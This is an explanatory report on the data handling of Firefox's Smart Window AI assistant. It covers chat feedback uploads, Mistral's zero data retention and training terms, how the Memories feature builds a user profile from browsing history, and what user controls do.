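### Chats that users share as feedback

The words "by default" in the September announcement most likely refer to feedback. Smart Window shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer. Clicking either opens a window where the user can add comments and, for negative feedback, choose reasons. The user then has to press Submit.

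At first, the feedback did not include the conversation. Mozilla's *Send feedback about Smart Window*, in a version from June 2026, lists what Mozilla receives:

- the thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- any comments
- the browser language
- the model
- the number of messages
- the versions of Firefox and Smart Window

Developers found this too little to work with, because they couldn't see what had led to a complaint or reproduce the problem.

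Mozilla therefore added the conversation itself to user feedback in the summer of 2026. According to the ticket, *Send user feedback payload via Glean*, testers confirmed the change in a 25 June test build and later in Firefox 152.0.4, a public release. The feedback window now shows a preview of the chat and a checkbox labeled "Include page content". If the box is checked, Mozilla also receives the text of pages that the assistant read during the conversation. The testing instructions include unchecking the box for the second test, which suggests that Firefox checks it by default.

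A user who clicks thumbs-down on a poor email summary could also be sending Mozilla the email unless they uncheck the box. This is easy to overlook because they may think they are only rating the answer. The preview makes this fairer than a hidden upload, but people who are annoyed with an answer don't necessarily read the preview closely.

Mozilla told users that it would receive feedback data when they submitted the form, but Firefox previously attached some of the data to every event in the feedback window, including the click that opened it. *Gate smart_window_user_feedback_data to primary button submit event only* records Mozilla's correction, which testers verified in June 2026. The extra data covered only the model, the number of messages and the version of the instructions given to the model. Mozilla added chat logs after the fix. If they had already been part of the same data, opening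 the window could have sent one.

### Who can read a shared chat

Mozilla protects shared chats better than ordinary telemetry. Its developers put the chat log in its own field, labeled "highly sensitive", separate from details such as the model. Firefox sends feedback in a special type of report, which Mozilla defines as having no client ID, stricter access rules and a shorter retention period than usual.

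Firefox sends these reports using Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a standard that separates the sender's address from the content. Mozilla's *Using Oblivious HTTP in Firefox on Glean* explains that the data passes through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the user's network address but can't read the report. It passes the report, without the address, to Mozilla, which can read it. Fastly runs the relay for Mozilla.

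In the feedback article, Mozilla calls submissions anonymous. That was a fair description of a thumbs-down and a model name, provided users left personal details out of their comments as advised, but it is harder to defend for a full conversation. OHTTP hides who sent the report but not its contents, and Mozilla warns in its own rules that the protection works only if the contents are non-identifying. Mozilla can check a fixed list of fields in advance, but not a chat in which someone has pasted their cover letter.

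Only an approved group of Firefox staff may read the submissions, for product improvement and safety reviews. Mozilla promises in the Privacy Notice never to review shared chats without the user's consent, and pressing Submit appears to count as that consent.

Mozilla deletes feedback after one year. The original plan, in Mozilla's internal request for the support article (*New SUMO article for "Smart Window User Feedback"*), was 30 days. The request doesn't explain the change. The one-year period applies to "feedback submissions", which should include the chat log, but the June article doesn't mention chat logs or set a separate period for them.

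Users probably can't withdraw a chat during that year. Mozilla removes the identifiers, so it has no reliable way to find one person's submission, and deleting the chat in Firefox affects only the copy on the device.

### Experiments

Mozilla often runs experiments on a small share of users, and the Smart Window notice allows temporary experiments to use additional technical, performance, location, settings, interaction and browsing data. The list doesn't include content, so an experiment shouldn't give Mozilla a reason to keep chat text without asking.

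Including browsing data still departs from normal practice, since Mozilla does not list it among the data used for ordinary Firefox studies. In the general notice, Mozilla promises to use OHTTP to send browsing data in the rare cases where it needs a limited amount to maintain or improve Firefox. The Smart Window notice doesn't repeat this promise. The promise may still apply, since the two notices don't conflict on this point, but it would be better if Mozilla said so.

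Mozilla's promise to give notice of material changes is weaker than asking for consent, and Mozilla decides which changes are material. Firefox has a setting to opt out of studies, which probably covers any Smart Window experiments that Mozilla runs as studies.

### The license to questions and answers

In the Terms of Use, users give Mozilla a "perpetual, irrevocable" license. This could alarm someone who has read that Mozilla keeps nothing, and they could reasonably ask why it would need permanent rights to text it discards within seconds.

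The license lets Mozilla use a prompt "solely as necessary to respond to your query and provide the Outputs". To handle a prompt, Firefox and Mozilla copy it, may shorten it or combine it with other text, and pass it to another company. These acts could require permission from whoever owns the text, which the license gives. "Perpetual" and "irrevocable" mean that a user can't withdraw the permission later and claim that Mozilla had no right to forward the text. They don't require Mozilla to keep anything, and the license permits little more once the assistant has answered.

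The license covers only what is necessary to answer users' questions, which helps users. Training a model on the questions is not necessary to answer them, so the license would not cover it. To store questions and train on them, Mozilla would have to change the Privacy Notice and get wider permission than the Terms now give it. The license also does not cover staff reading shared chats to improve the product, so Mozilla has to rely on the consent users give when they share feedback.

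The license to the assistant's answers is looser. Mozilla assigns its rights in the answers to the user but keeps a perpetual license "so that it can continue providing you with Smart Window". This covers ordinary uses such as sending earlier answers back through Mozilla's server when the user continues a conversation. But the wording doesn't include "solely as necessary", so Mozilla could argue that analyzing old answers also helps it continue providing the service. Mozilla's promise in the Privacy Notice not to retain chat logs without permission prevents this, because chat logs contain the answers as well as the questions.

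The Terms also require users to guarantee that they have all the rights needed for Smart Window to use their inputs, which include material they select as well as text they type. Someone who asks for a summary of a newspaper article or a colleague's email is unlikely to have checked for those rights. The clause protects Mozilla if the newspaper or the colleague objects, and it applies whether or not Mozilla keeps a copy of the input.

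## What zero data retention asks of Mistral

Once the Mozilla proxy forwards a prompt, Mozilla's own storage rules no longer protect the text. The company running the model then controls what happens to it, and model providers commonly keep requests for about a month. Zero data retention is an exception, so Mozilla has to get each provider to agree to it.

Mistral AI's technical documentation page *Zero data retention* explains that, for customers with this arrangement, Mistral does not store or log a request or its answer for longer than it needs to generate the answer. The arrangement applies to Mistral's API, through which other companies' software sends text to its models. Mozilla's proxy would use this API if Mistral hosts Mistral Small 4 for Firefox, as the joint announcement suggests.

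### Why providers keep requests

Mistral keeps ordinary API prompts and answers for 30 days after each request to monitor abuse. It began doing this in May 2024, according to Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024). Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives the same period, which appears to be current. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, compared the July 2026 revision with the previous version sentence by sentence, and the 30-day rule is not among the changes. The September revision concerned the chatbot's memory feature, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Privacy Policy*.

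Providers store requests because abuse is often visible only across many of them. One request for a polite email from a bank looks harmless, but two hundred such requests with different customers' names look like phishing. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default (Physea Labs, *How long do vendors keep your data*, 2026).

Some providers won't agree to zero data retention for every model. According to a help page that lebovic shared in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Smart Window doesn't include these models. If Mozilla added one under that rule, its statement that providers keep nothing would be false for that model.

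Thirty days of logs would be less useful to a provider for Smart Window than usual. Every prompt arrives from Mozilla, so the phishing requests would be mixed in with those of all other Firefox users, and the provider could not tell who sent them. Mozilla could match a request to an account, but if the text isn't kept, nobody can later read what an abusive user asked.

### Who can get it, and for which services

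Mistral offers zero data retention to organizations that pay for the API by usage. They must request it and give a legitimate reason, and Mistral approves or denies the request at its discretion, according to Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?*. The help page doesn't list what reasons qualify. Mozilla probably had little difficulty getting approval, since it had already told its users that providers keep nothing, and Mistral wanted the partnership enough to advertise it.

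The arrangement covers "stateless" requests, where the service has no need to remember anything after it has answered. One of these is the chat completion, the standard way to send a conversation to a model and get the next reply. Mistral excludes services that have to store data in order to work:

- Agents and Conversations, which keep track of a task or chat on Mistral's servers
- uploaded files, document libraries and files for batch processing
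- Mistral's own chatbot and its work assistant
- Studio Observability, a tool that stores records of requests so that developers can examine them later

Smart Window fits well in the category that zero data retention covers. Firefox keeps the chat on the device, resends it with each question and runs the history searches itself, so Mozilla doesn't need Mistral to store anything. If Mozilla had built the assistant on Mistral's Agents service instead, the 2025 privacy policy would have allowed Mistral to keep the prompts and answers until the account closed.

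Observability is the exclusion most likely to lead to accidental data retention. Developers use tools like it to find out why a model gave a bad answer. If Mozilla sent it records of Smart Window requests, Mistral would store them despite the zero-retention setting. There is no sign that Mozilla does this.

Mistral also excludes experimental "Labs" models and public previews from zero data retention. Mistral Small 4 is an ordinary release, so the exclusion shouldn't affect it. But Mistral says it is fine-tuning its models for regional languages, and if Mozilla tested a preview of a new model on Firefox users, the standard arrangement would not cover their prompts.

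Mistral's documents have been inconsistent about this exclusion. An earlier clause that ConductAtlas quotes allowed training on data from Labs models unless the customer had activated zero data retention, which implies that customers could activate it for those models. Under the terms of 5 August 2026, retention choices for other products do not carry over to Labs or preview models, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026). An AI model wrote that summary, but it matches Mistral's current documentation.

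### What Mistral can still hold

Zero retention applies to the text of prompts and answers. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the standard contract on personal data for business customers, allows Mistral to process other records, such as usage events and performance and billing figures. Mistral may turn these into aggregated or anonymized statistics and use them to improve its products, but not to train models.

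For Firefox, the billing records would show how much text Mozilla sent, and the invoice would be in Mozilla's name. The 2025 privacy policy set retention periods of ten years for invoices and one year for technical connection data. Neither should identify a Firefox user, because the connection comes from Mozilla's server.

It is less clear whether zero data retention allows short-lived caches. Because Firefox resends the whole conversation with each question, a provider could save computing time by keeping a processed copy of the earlier messages for a few minutes. Read literally, Mistral's definition rules this out, since Mistral no longer needs the text once it has generated the answer. But the documentation doesn't mention caches, and an engineer might not think of one as storage. A copy deleted after five minutes is a small risk compared with a 30-day log, but "zero" would still be slightly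 inaccurate.

The law can also override the arrangement. Under the addendum, Mistral processes personal data only on the customer's instructions unless the law requires otherwise, in which case it must tell the customer unless the law forbids it. A court could therefore order Mistral to start saving prompts from Firefox and to keep the order secret, and Mozilla would go on telling users in good faith that providers store nothing. The order could not recover prompts Mistral had already discarded.

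### One prompt, three routes through Firefox

Suppose a Firefox user in Lyon opens a blood test result on a patient portal and asks what a high ferritin level means. The prompt contains the question and the text of the result, including the user's name. The user can send this prompt to a Mistral model in three ways, and Mistral's duties differ in each.

If the user selects Mistral Small 4 in Smart Window, the prompt goes through Mozilla, and Mozilla's agreement with Mistral applies. The user can also connect Smart Window to a custom endpoint, which can be a remote service. They could presumably enter the address of Mistral's API and their own key, which would put the request under Mistral's ordinary API terms.

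They can also open the chatbot sidebar and paste the result into Mistral's consumer chatbot. Mozilla still called it Le Chat in September 2026, although Mistral had switched to the name Vibe in its privacy policy in July.

| Route | What Mistral keeps of the text | For how long | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Window with Mistral Small 4 (zero data retention) | Nothing once it has answered | Only while generating the answer | No text left to train on |
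| Custom endpoint with the user's own key (standard API) | Prompt and answer | 30 days | Possible, depending on the plan and the account's settings |
| Chatbot sidebar (consumer chat) | The whole conversation | Until the user deletes it or the account, plus a short grace period | Yes, unless the user has opted out |

The entry for Smart Window assumes that Mistral hosts the model and that its agreement with Mozilla matches its published definition.

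The sidebar conversation has the weakest protection of the three. Mistral does not offer zero data retention in its chatbot on any plan, because the chatbot has to store conversations to show users their history. After a user deletes a conversation, Mistral allows itself a grace period before erasing it, to prevent accidental loss, and also lists monitoring and legal retention as reasons for delay. If the user never deletes the conversation, the blood test could stay on Mistral's servers for years.

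The contract is also different in the sidebar. The user in Lyon would accept Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area*, and someone in Toronto would accept its *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025). In both cases Mistral is the "controller", the EU's legal term for the company that decides how and why to use personal data, so the user can ask Mistral directly to send a copy of the data or delete it.

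Under the standard addendum, by contrast, Mistral is only a "processor" working for its customer. If a Smart Window user asked Mistral for their data, Mistral would pass the request to Mozilla. With zero retention, Mistral should have no text to find.

The two products also handle feedback differently. A thumbs-down in Smart Window goes to Mozilla, along with the chat if the user submits it. In Mistral's chatbot, a thumbs-down with a comment lets Mistral use the rating, prompt and answer to improve its models, whichever plan the user has, according to Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*. That could include sensitive information, such as a blood test that the user says the chatbot misread.

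Users who see the name Mistral in two places in the same browser could easily assume that the same rules apply to both.

### Training is a separate question

Mistral treats retention and training as separate settings. If a customer opts out of training, Mistral can still keep their prompts on its servers for 30 days. In principle a customer could have zero retention without opting out of training, but Mistral would then have nothing to train on once it had answered. In practice, zero retention therefore also prevents training on the requests it covers.

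The training rules matter for customers without zero data retention, and Mistral made them harder to follow in 2026. In May, Mistral AI's *Privacy* said without qualification that Mistral didn't train on data sent through the API. ConductAtlas shows that in July, Mistral removed a sentence from its privacy policy that had ruled out training on data from the paid API and the enterprise version of the chatbot.

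Mistral also changed the data processing addendum that month. The earlier version allowed training unless the customer had opted out or used a product that was "opted-out by default". The new one allows it unless the customer "is or has opted-out", according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Data Processing Addendum* (2026). The change is probably a simplification of the wording, because "is" can cover customers whom Mistral opts out automatically.

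A July copy of Mistral AI's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* lists everyone on the paid "Scale" plan for the API among the customers opted out of training by default. By November, Mistral's help page on training stated that pay-as-you-go customers had the right to opt out at any time, but not whether training was on until they did. Paying customers may still be opted out by default, but it would be unwise to rely on that without checking the account. Mistral may train on the data of customers on the free plan unless they opt out.

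None of this should affect Smart Window users who choose Mistral Small 4. Mozilla rules out storing conversations for training unless the user opts in, so Mozilla would have had to opt out or get a contractual ban even if Mistral's defaults were favorable. It does affect someone who connects their own Mistral key as a custom endpoint, perhaps believing that a direct connection is more private.

Paying for the consumer chatbot doesn't keep conversations out of training either. Mistral uses data from the free, Pro and Student plans unless the user opts out, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service*. In May, Mistral's documentation still listed Pro and Team conversations as excluded by default, but by November its help page listed only Enterprise customers. Sidebar users can opt out only in their Mistral account, because Firefox doesn't control the setting.

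In its 2025 terms for consumers outside the EU, Mistral reserves the right to use conversations that its automated moderation flags, even if the user has opted out, both to improve its products and to enforce its rules. Moderation systems make mistakes, and one might wrongly flag a frank medical or sexual question.

### Access while the model is answering

Even with zero retention, the provider receives the prompt in readable form. To explain the blood test, the model has to process the result, including the name on it, on the provider's machines. During those few seconds, an intruder or an employee with enough access could copy the text, and the copy would remain after the provider deleted the original.

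Mistral's addendum reduces this risk by requiring everyone Mistral authorizes to handle personal data to keep it confidential. It also removes Mistral's permission to use API data for abuse monitoring when a customer has zero retention. Staff therefore have less reason to look at a request, and no archive of old requests to search. Most of the benefit comes from not having that archive. A break-in at a company that stores prompts for 30 days can expose a month of blood tests, cover letters and private emails. If the company stores no prompts, the intruder can get only what passes through before someone notices.

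If a user of the consumer chatbot reports an answer to support, a limited number of Mistral employees can also view the reported content, according to Mistral AI's *Can other people view my conversations?*.

### Whether every model gets the same treatment

Mozilla tells users that all Smart Window models follow the same data handling standards, which most likely means it requires zero data retention from every provider. This is a sensible policy because few people choosing between "Fast" and "Flexible" will think to compare privacy terms.

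But providers that meet the same requirement may still handle data differently. Zero data retention has no single industry definition, so each provider decides which services it covers and what the exceptions are. One provider might delete a prompt as soon as it has answered, while another might keep a temporary copy for a day to speed up later replies, and both might call this zero retention. Mozilla could remove such differences by writing its own definition into every contract. It says in its support article that it sets the standards, which suggests that it does something like this, but it doesn't say what the standards are.

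Google's terms almost certainly apply to the "Fast" option, but Google sells access to Gemini through more than one service, and Mozilla's support article doesn't specify which one Mozilla uses or any special terms it has agreed to. For Alibaba's Qwen, it is unclear which company hosts the model and therefore whose terms apply. A term-by-term comparison with Mistral would be guesswork.

Mozilla's statement is best read as a minimum requirement for every provider. If the statement is accurate, users don't get shorter retention by choosing Mistral over Gemini. They may still prefer Mistral for other reasons, such as where it is based or how well it handles French.

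### Why the maker need not receive the data

Because Mistral Small 4 is an open-weight model, meaning one that others can download, a company can run it without sending anything to Mistral. Whoever operates the servers receives the prompts, so the retention promise has a different meaning depending on the host:

- If Mistral runs the model, it receives every prompt, and its agreement to delete them protects the user directly.
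- If a cloud company runs it, Mistral normally receives no prompts. Its addendum limits it to handling personal data for technical support in such cases, and in its 2024 terms for cloud customers Mistral AI said that it couldn't access their data. The user then depends on the cloud company's retention terms.
- If Mozilla runs the model on machines that it controls, the prompt needn't reach any separate model provider, and Mozilla's own promise not to keep chat logs does all the work.

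In the last two cases, Mistral could keep a zero data retention agreement without doing anything, so the agreement would hardly matter. Users therefore have good reason to care more about who hosts a model than about who made it. For example, someone who avoids Qwen because Alibaba is a Chinese company may be worrying about a company that never sees their prompts.

Mistral also offers business customers a version they can run on their own infrastructure. Under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), customers whose subscriptions have usage limits send Mistral quarterly counts of things such as seats or pages. These counts reveal far less than the text of requests would. Mozilla wouldn't need even this arrangement for Mistral Small 4.

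Hosting by Mistral would not necessarily keep the data away from Google either. Mistral's European service runs mainly on Google Cloud in Ireland, according to *Mistral AI*, from Europe Alternatives, a directory of European technology companies. The blood test from Lyon could therefore pass through a Google data center even if the user chose Mistral to avoid Google. Google would be Mistral's subcontractor, and the addendum requires Mistral to hold subcontractors to the same data protection standards and makes Mistral liable to its customer if they fail to meet them. That is better protection than Google's ordinary terms for the public, but it does not provide the independence from American companies that "sovereign AI" might suggest.

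The directory also quotes Mistral's help center as saying that data stays in the European Union by default and goes to the United States only if the customer uses a separate American connection. Mozilla might well use that connection for users in North America, because closer servers respond faster.

### What the contract might contain

Mozilla and Mistral have not published their contract, so outsiders don't know whether Mozilla has the standard version of zero data retention or negotiated its own, which exceptions apply, or whether Mozilla can audit Mistral's systems. Mistral's standard addendum gives customers a limited right to an audit, but a partner as prominent as Mozilla may have agreed to different terms, better or worse.

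The March 2026 addendum mentions zero data retention only as an exception to abuse monitoring and doesn't define it. It gives the general retention period for personal data as "the duration of the Agreement". The precise promise, that Mistral keeps text no longer than it needs to produce an answer, is in the technical documentation, which companies often revise. If Mozilla has the standard agreement rather than a negotiated one, a change to that page could change what Firefox users get. A negotiated contract could prevent this by including the definition.

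Mistral also gave business customers less protection from changes to its standard terms on 25 September 2026, nine days after the partnership was announced. Customers who objected to a material change could previously stay on the old terms for up to 12 months. Now their only remedy is to stop using the service before the change takes effect, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*. If those terms bind Mozilla and Mistral weakened its retention rules, Mozilla would have to accept the change, negotiate an exception, move the model to another host, or remove it from Smart Window.

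## How Memories turns browsing history into a profile

The prompts sent to Mistral or another model provider can contain facts that the user never typed, many of which come from the user's Memories. Mozilla's support article on Memories gives examples such as "Follows WNBA league standings" and "Plans trips to Austin". One such statement reveals little, but a few dozen amount to a profile, which Firefox updates in the background.

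Firefox stores Memories on the device and doesn't sync them. But it has to send browsing data to a server to create them, and the finished Memories leave the device when the assistant uses them. Linuxiac lists "local memories" among the features of Smart Window, a description that is accurate only about storage.

### From browsing history to a Memory

In the Privacy Notice, Mozilla gives the example of someone who searches for "vegan restaurants", chats about vegan substitutions in recipes and asks whether Oreos are vegan. Smart Window may then infer an interest in veganism. The process goes roughly like this:

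1. Firefox gathers recent browsing from Classic and Smart Windows and messages from Smart Window chats. It never uses activity from Private Windows.
2. Firefox condenses this material on the device and sends it to a Mozilla server.
3. A large language model turns it into short statements, such as "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine".
4. Further steps remove duplicates and statements on sensitive topics.
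5. Firefox stores the remaining statements on the device. Mozilla promises to keep none of the data on its servers.

Users can't write a Memory themselves. If they ask the assistant to remember something, it can do so only for the rest of that chat.

Mozilla writes in the support article that the data "is not accessible to Mozilla", but adds in the next sentence that Mozilla's servers briefly process the data. The first statement can only be true of the finished Memories on the device.

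In Mozilla's code from April 2026, Firefox reduces the visits to three ranked lists, so the server does not receive the whole history. At first setup, the lists contain up to 100 websites, 100 page titles and 10 groups of searches. Later updates contain up to 30 websites, 60 page titles and 10 groups of searches. Firefox also takes up to 50 messages from chats, favoring recent ones.

This is much less than a full copy of the history, and it leaves out the text of the pages. But titles and searches are often the most revealing part. A title like "How to file for divorce in Ontario" reveals nearly as much as the page itself.

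Firefox also feeds the existing Memories into the process, apparently so the model can avoid repeating them. If so, each update sends the list on the device back to the server.

Mozilla's newer development code of 3 December 2026, which may not have reached ordinary users yet, groups browsing and chats from the same period into one bundle. The model can then connect a page about a medical condition with a question the user asked ten minutes later. This should make Memories more accurate, but it also tells the model more about what the user was doing.

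Mozilla doesn't clearly say who runs this model. It refers only to processing on "a Mozilla server", but for ordinary chats that server forwards the text to an outside provider, and it may do the same here. In the *Get started* article, Mozilla's storage promise for chats also covers the model providers, but for the data behind Memories it promises only that nothing stays on "our servers". The same agreements with providers probably cover both, but Mozilla should say so, because a summary of two months of browsing is more sensitive than most single questions.

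When people connect their own model, their chats bypass Mozilla's server. The data for Memories appears to bypass it too, but Mozilla says in the notice only that its server processes this data "by default". Anyone who connects a local model to keep their browsing away from Mozilla would be safer turning off learning as well.

### When Firefox updates the profile

Mozilla's support article gives the conditions for creating and updating Memories. The table compares the article's May 2026 version with Firefox's code from March and April.

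| Event | Published condition | Condition in the code |
|---|---|---|
| First setup | Up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit comes first | Same limits, and at least 10 visits in the past 60 days |
| New pages | At least 30 since the last update | Necessary, but normally not sufficient |
| Change in browsing | A noticeable change, with at least 10 visits in 60 days | Normally necessary in addition to the 30 pages |
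| New chat messages | At least 10 | At least 10 |

Each visit counts as one item toward the published limit of 3,000, so opening the same page five times counts as five items. Someone who makes 100 visits a day would reach the limit after 30 days.

The support article presents the last three conditions as alternatives, but the March code requires both browsing conditions to be met. A user who reads the same news sites every day could visit 30 new pages without causing an update, because their habits haven't changed. Firefox then resets the page count to zero. It also waits at least six hours between updates from browsing history. The condition for chats is separate, and the code for it matches the published figure.

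Firefox calculates two scores for each browsing session to detect a change, according to Mozilla's April descriptions of the files. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two patterns are identical and rises as they differ. The other is the average surprisal. The surprisal of an event with probability *p* is −log *p*, so a visit that was unlikely given the user's earlier habits scores high. Firefox compares these scores with thresholds that it appears to derive from the user's own past sessions. A sudden interest in mortgages or a new town would probably push the scores above these thresholds, so Firefox is most likely to update the profile when something in the user's life has changed.

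The published conditions may soon be out of date. In the December development code, either enough new pages or enough new messages will trigger an update after the waiting period, and the component that detected changes in browsing no longer appears. If Mozilla releases this version, Firefox will send browsing data more often for people with steady browsing habits.

On 2 September, *Очистили историю в Firefox?* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, still gave the figures for first setup as 60 days and 3,000 entries.

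Updates pause when no Smart Window is open, but once the user opens one again, Firefox may use the browsing from the time in between. Someone who opens Smart Window once a week can therefore have a week of ordinary browsing added to the profile. Since Firefox 151.0.2, users can also make Smart Window the default window type, in which case updates will rarely pause.

### The filters for sensitive topics

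Mozilla says it has filters to "help prevent" Memories about topics such as health, finance and legal matters. It is right not to promise that they will catch everything. In the code, a large language model reviews the draft Memories and removes the sensitive ones. Models make mistakes in this kind of judgment, especially when the wording seems innocent. For example, the filter might remove "Seeks treatment for depression" but miss "Researches clinics in Toronto".

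The filter's timing matters more than its accuracy because it works on draft Memories, after the page titles and searches behind them have left the device. If someone reads about bankruptcy every evening, the filter may keep that topic out of the stored profile, but the server has still processed the page titles.

The December code also has a detector for identifying details, including social security numbers, credit cards, bank accounts, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Its description doesn't specify whether it runs before or after Firefox sends the data. Either way, it would not catch a page title about a disease.

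Mozilla also gives health, finance and law only as examples, and it doesn't publish a full list. A Memory about halal recipes or a particular church's events could indicate the user's religion. European law has special rules for inferred data of this kind.

### How a Memory reaches the model provider

Suppose that Firefox has stored "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine", and the user now asks for a dinner recipe without mentioning diet. A small model on the device turns the question and each Memory into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning. Firefox compares the lists using cosine similarity:

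similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the April code, Firefox selects up to five Memories that score at least 0.22. A comment in the code still gives the minimum as 0.3, so Mozilla has probably lowered it, which lets in Memories less related to the question.

The selected Memories then go to the model provider as part of the prompt. The privacy of this copy depends on the provider's promise to delete the prompt, even though the Memories themselves are stored on the device.

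The design has a privacy advantage. Firefox selects Memories on the device, so the provider doesn't need the whole profile to answer one question. A user with 80 Memories reveals at most five of them in a selection.

The selection relies on an on-device model, which may also explain why Smart Window doesn't personalize answers on computers with less than 4 GB of available memory. Creating Memories happens mostly on the server, and the April conditions for it don't include a direct check of the computer's memory. A user with a low-memory computer might therefore be sending browsing data to create Memories that the assistant never uses.

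The list of Memories used in an answer should open automatically the first time an answer uses them. The tester rdoghi (2026) reported in *Memories Applied Callout / Memories used menu does not auto open* that it did not open in an early test version, and Mozilla fixed this in Firefox 150. The list helps users learn that the profile exists.

### How long Memories last

According to the Privacy Notice, Memories expire automatically "after a limited period" unless later activity shows that they are still relevant. Mozilla doesn't specify how long that period is. A Memory about vegan recipes could last indefinitely if the user looks them up every week, while one about a single trip should eventually disappear.

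The December code has a maintenance task that ages Memories and deletes those that have decayed. Each Memory has a score, which presumably falls over time. The task runs on its own schedule, even when there is no new data to learn from, but its description doesn't cover what happens if the user stops opening Smart Window. Deleting the Memories by hand is therefore safer for anyone who stops using the feature.

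### What the controls do

Users can view their Memories in the settings and delete them one at a time or all at once. Deleting a Memory appears to remove it from storage. Firefox's code has both a "soft" deletion, which only hides a Memory, and a "hard" deletion, which removes it, and according to a comment in the code, developers should use the hard version for deletions by users.

The other controls are easier to misunderstand:

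| Action | Effect | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the browsing history | Removes the record of visited pages | Firefox keeps and uses existing Memories |
| Turn off both learning settings | Stops new Memories | The assistant uses existing Memories |
| Turn off Memories for one chat | Keeps Memories out of that chat's answers | Firefox may create new Memories from the chat |
| Delete one Memory | Removes that statement | Firefox may infer it again from new activity |
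| Delete all Memories | Empties the profile | Firefox creates new Memories if learning is on |

Clearing the history is the step most likely to mislead people. Since Firefox 150, it has also deleted Smart Window chats from the chosen period, a change that omarg requested in *Update Clear browsing data and cookies to clear Chat Conversations*. But the conclusions that Smart Window drew from the deleted pages and chats remain. Someone who clears the history to hide a surprise trip from their partner may leave behind a Memory that names the city. Users can delete Memories separately, as Antipov's article explains, although its subheading wrongly describes the result as an undeletable imprint of the user's online life.

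Mozilla may be working on a way to delete Memories along with the history or chats they came from. In the December code, Firefox records the source pages and chats for each bundle of activity, so that a "revocation hook" can match them when the user deletes history or a conversation.

In *The Memories toggle button is displayed as ON*, the tester rdoghi (2026) expected that turning off both learning settings would also switch off the Memories button in the chat box. The button stayed on, and a second check confirmed that the assistant was still using old Memories. Mozilla's developers closed the report without making a change because the settings control only whether Firefox creates Memories.

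Their distinction is logical, but the words "learn from" don't make it obvious. An earlier version was worse because turning off learning hid the button, leaving users with old Memories no quick way to keep them out of a chat. Mozilla fixed that in Firefox 150 after Mardak's ticket, *smartbar memory toggle should be shown when memories exist*.

In the April code, each update from browsing history starts where the previous one ended. If a user turns off learning for a month and then turns it back on, Firefox can read that month's history, up to its limit of 500 visits. The support article doesn't mention this. To keep a period out of the profile for good, the user has to browse in a Private Window or delete that part of the history before turning learning back on.

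### The March 2026 beta test

OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tested Smart Window in a beta of Firefox 149 and found Memories about searches and website visits from long before the reviewer turned the feature on. Firefox had used months of earlier history without warning. The reviewer called this the creepiest part of Smart Window and objected that the history had gone to third-party AI models.

The reviewer also wrote that a year or so of search history had gone to a model. That is probably too high, because the April code and the May support article both limit the first reading to 60 days, although the beta may have had a different limit. The complaint would be fair even at 60 days, since people don't expect a new feature to start by summarizing what they did before they turned it on.

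According to OMG! Ubuntu's paraphrase, Mozilla replied that this had been a mistake and that it would change the setup process to limit Memories to activity after the user opts in.

Mozilla does not appear to have made that change. In the April code, the first run still covers the previous 60 days. Mozilla describes the same practice in the May support article, and Antipov's report shows that the description was still current in September. In the September version of the *Get started* article, Memories can come from "anything stored in your browser history". A 23 November copy of the Privacy Notice doesn't exclude history from before the user opted in either.

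Mozilla may have decided that telling users and giving them a choice was enough. That would fix the secrecy, which was the worst part of the incident. But it differs from the fix OMG! Ubuntu reported, and Mozilla's documents don't explain the difference.

### What users see during setup

The most recent detailed account of setup is It's FOSS's *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little*, which tested Firefox 151.0.2 in May 2026. After choosing a model, the reviewer picked what Smart Window could learn from. The options included "Chats in Smart Window" and "Browsing activity across Firefox", both on by default.

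This is better than what OMG! Ubuntu described, because the user at least sees the question. Mozilla had also replaced the single setting "Learn from your activity" with separate ones for chats and browsing. jlevinsohn, in *[FE] Settings*, the ticket for that change, asked for wording that made clear which windows each setting covered. Mozilla chose not to carry over the old setting, so early testers who had turned learning off needed to check the new ones.

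People tend to click through setup screens, so many will leave both boxes ticked. They can tell from the label "Browsing activity across Firefox" which windows Firefox learns from, but not that it will start with the past two months of browsing.

Mozilla's later documents suggest different answers on whether the boxes are still ticked by default. Its September article describes what happens "if you turn on learning from your activity", which suggests that learning is off until the user acts. Its November notice tells users that they can "turn off Memory creation", which suggests the opposite. The notice is the binding document and matches what It's FOSS saw, so learning is probably still on by default.

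The legal grounds in the notice fit this reading. Mozilla relies on consent when users ask Smart Window to remember something or deliberately give it information. Otherwise it relies on "legitimate interest", which under European law doesn't require the user's prior agreement. Memories from ordinary browsing seem to fall under legitimate interest, though a user who has just seen a ticked box might think they had consented.

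The choice at setup matters because the March code starts the first run as soon as Smart Window is active and learning is on. By the time a user finds the setting, Firefox may already have sent the summary of their history. Leaving browsing unticked at setup and turning it on months later doesn't avoid this, because the first run covers the previous 60 days. Mozilla told OMG! Ubuntu that Memories would draw only on new activity. Users can get that result by clearing their browsing history just before they turn learning on.

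## Who can check the promises and who can enforce them

Anyone can check what Firefox sends, because the browser runs on their own computer. The storage promises are harder to check because no outsider can see whether Mozilla's server saved a prompt or whether Mistral deleted one. A regulator could demand this information, but none appears to have done so.

### Watching what leaves the browser

Besides reading Firefox's code, a user can record what the browser sends. The usual tool is an interception proxy such as mitmproxy, a free program that sits between the browser and the internet. Once the user sets the browser to trust mitmproxy's certificate, the program decrypts each request, records it and passes it on.

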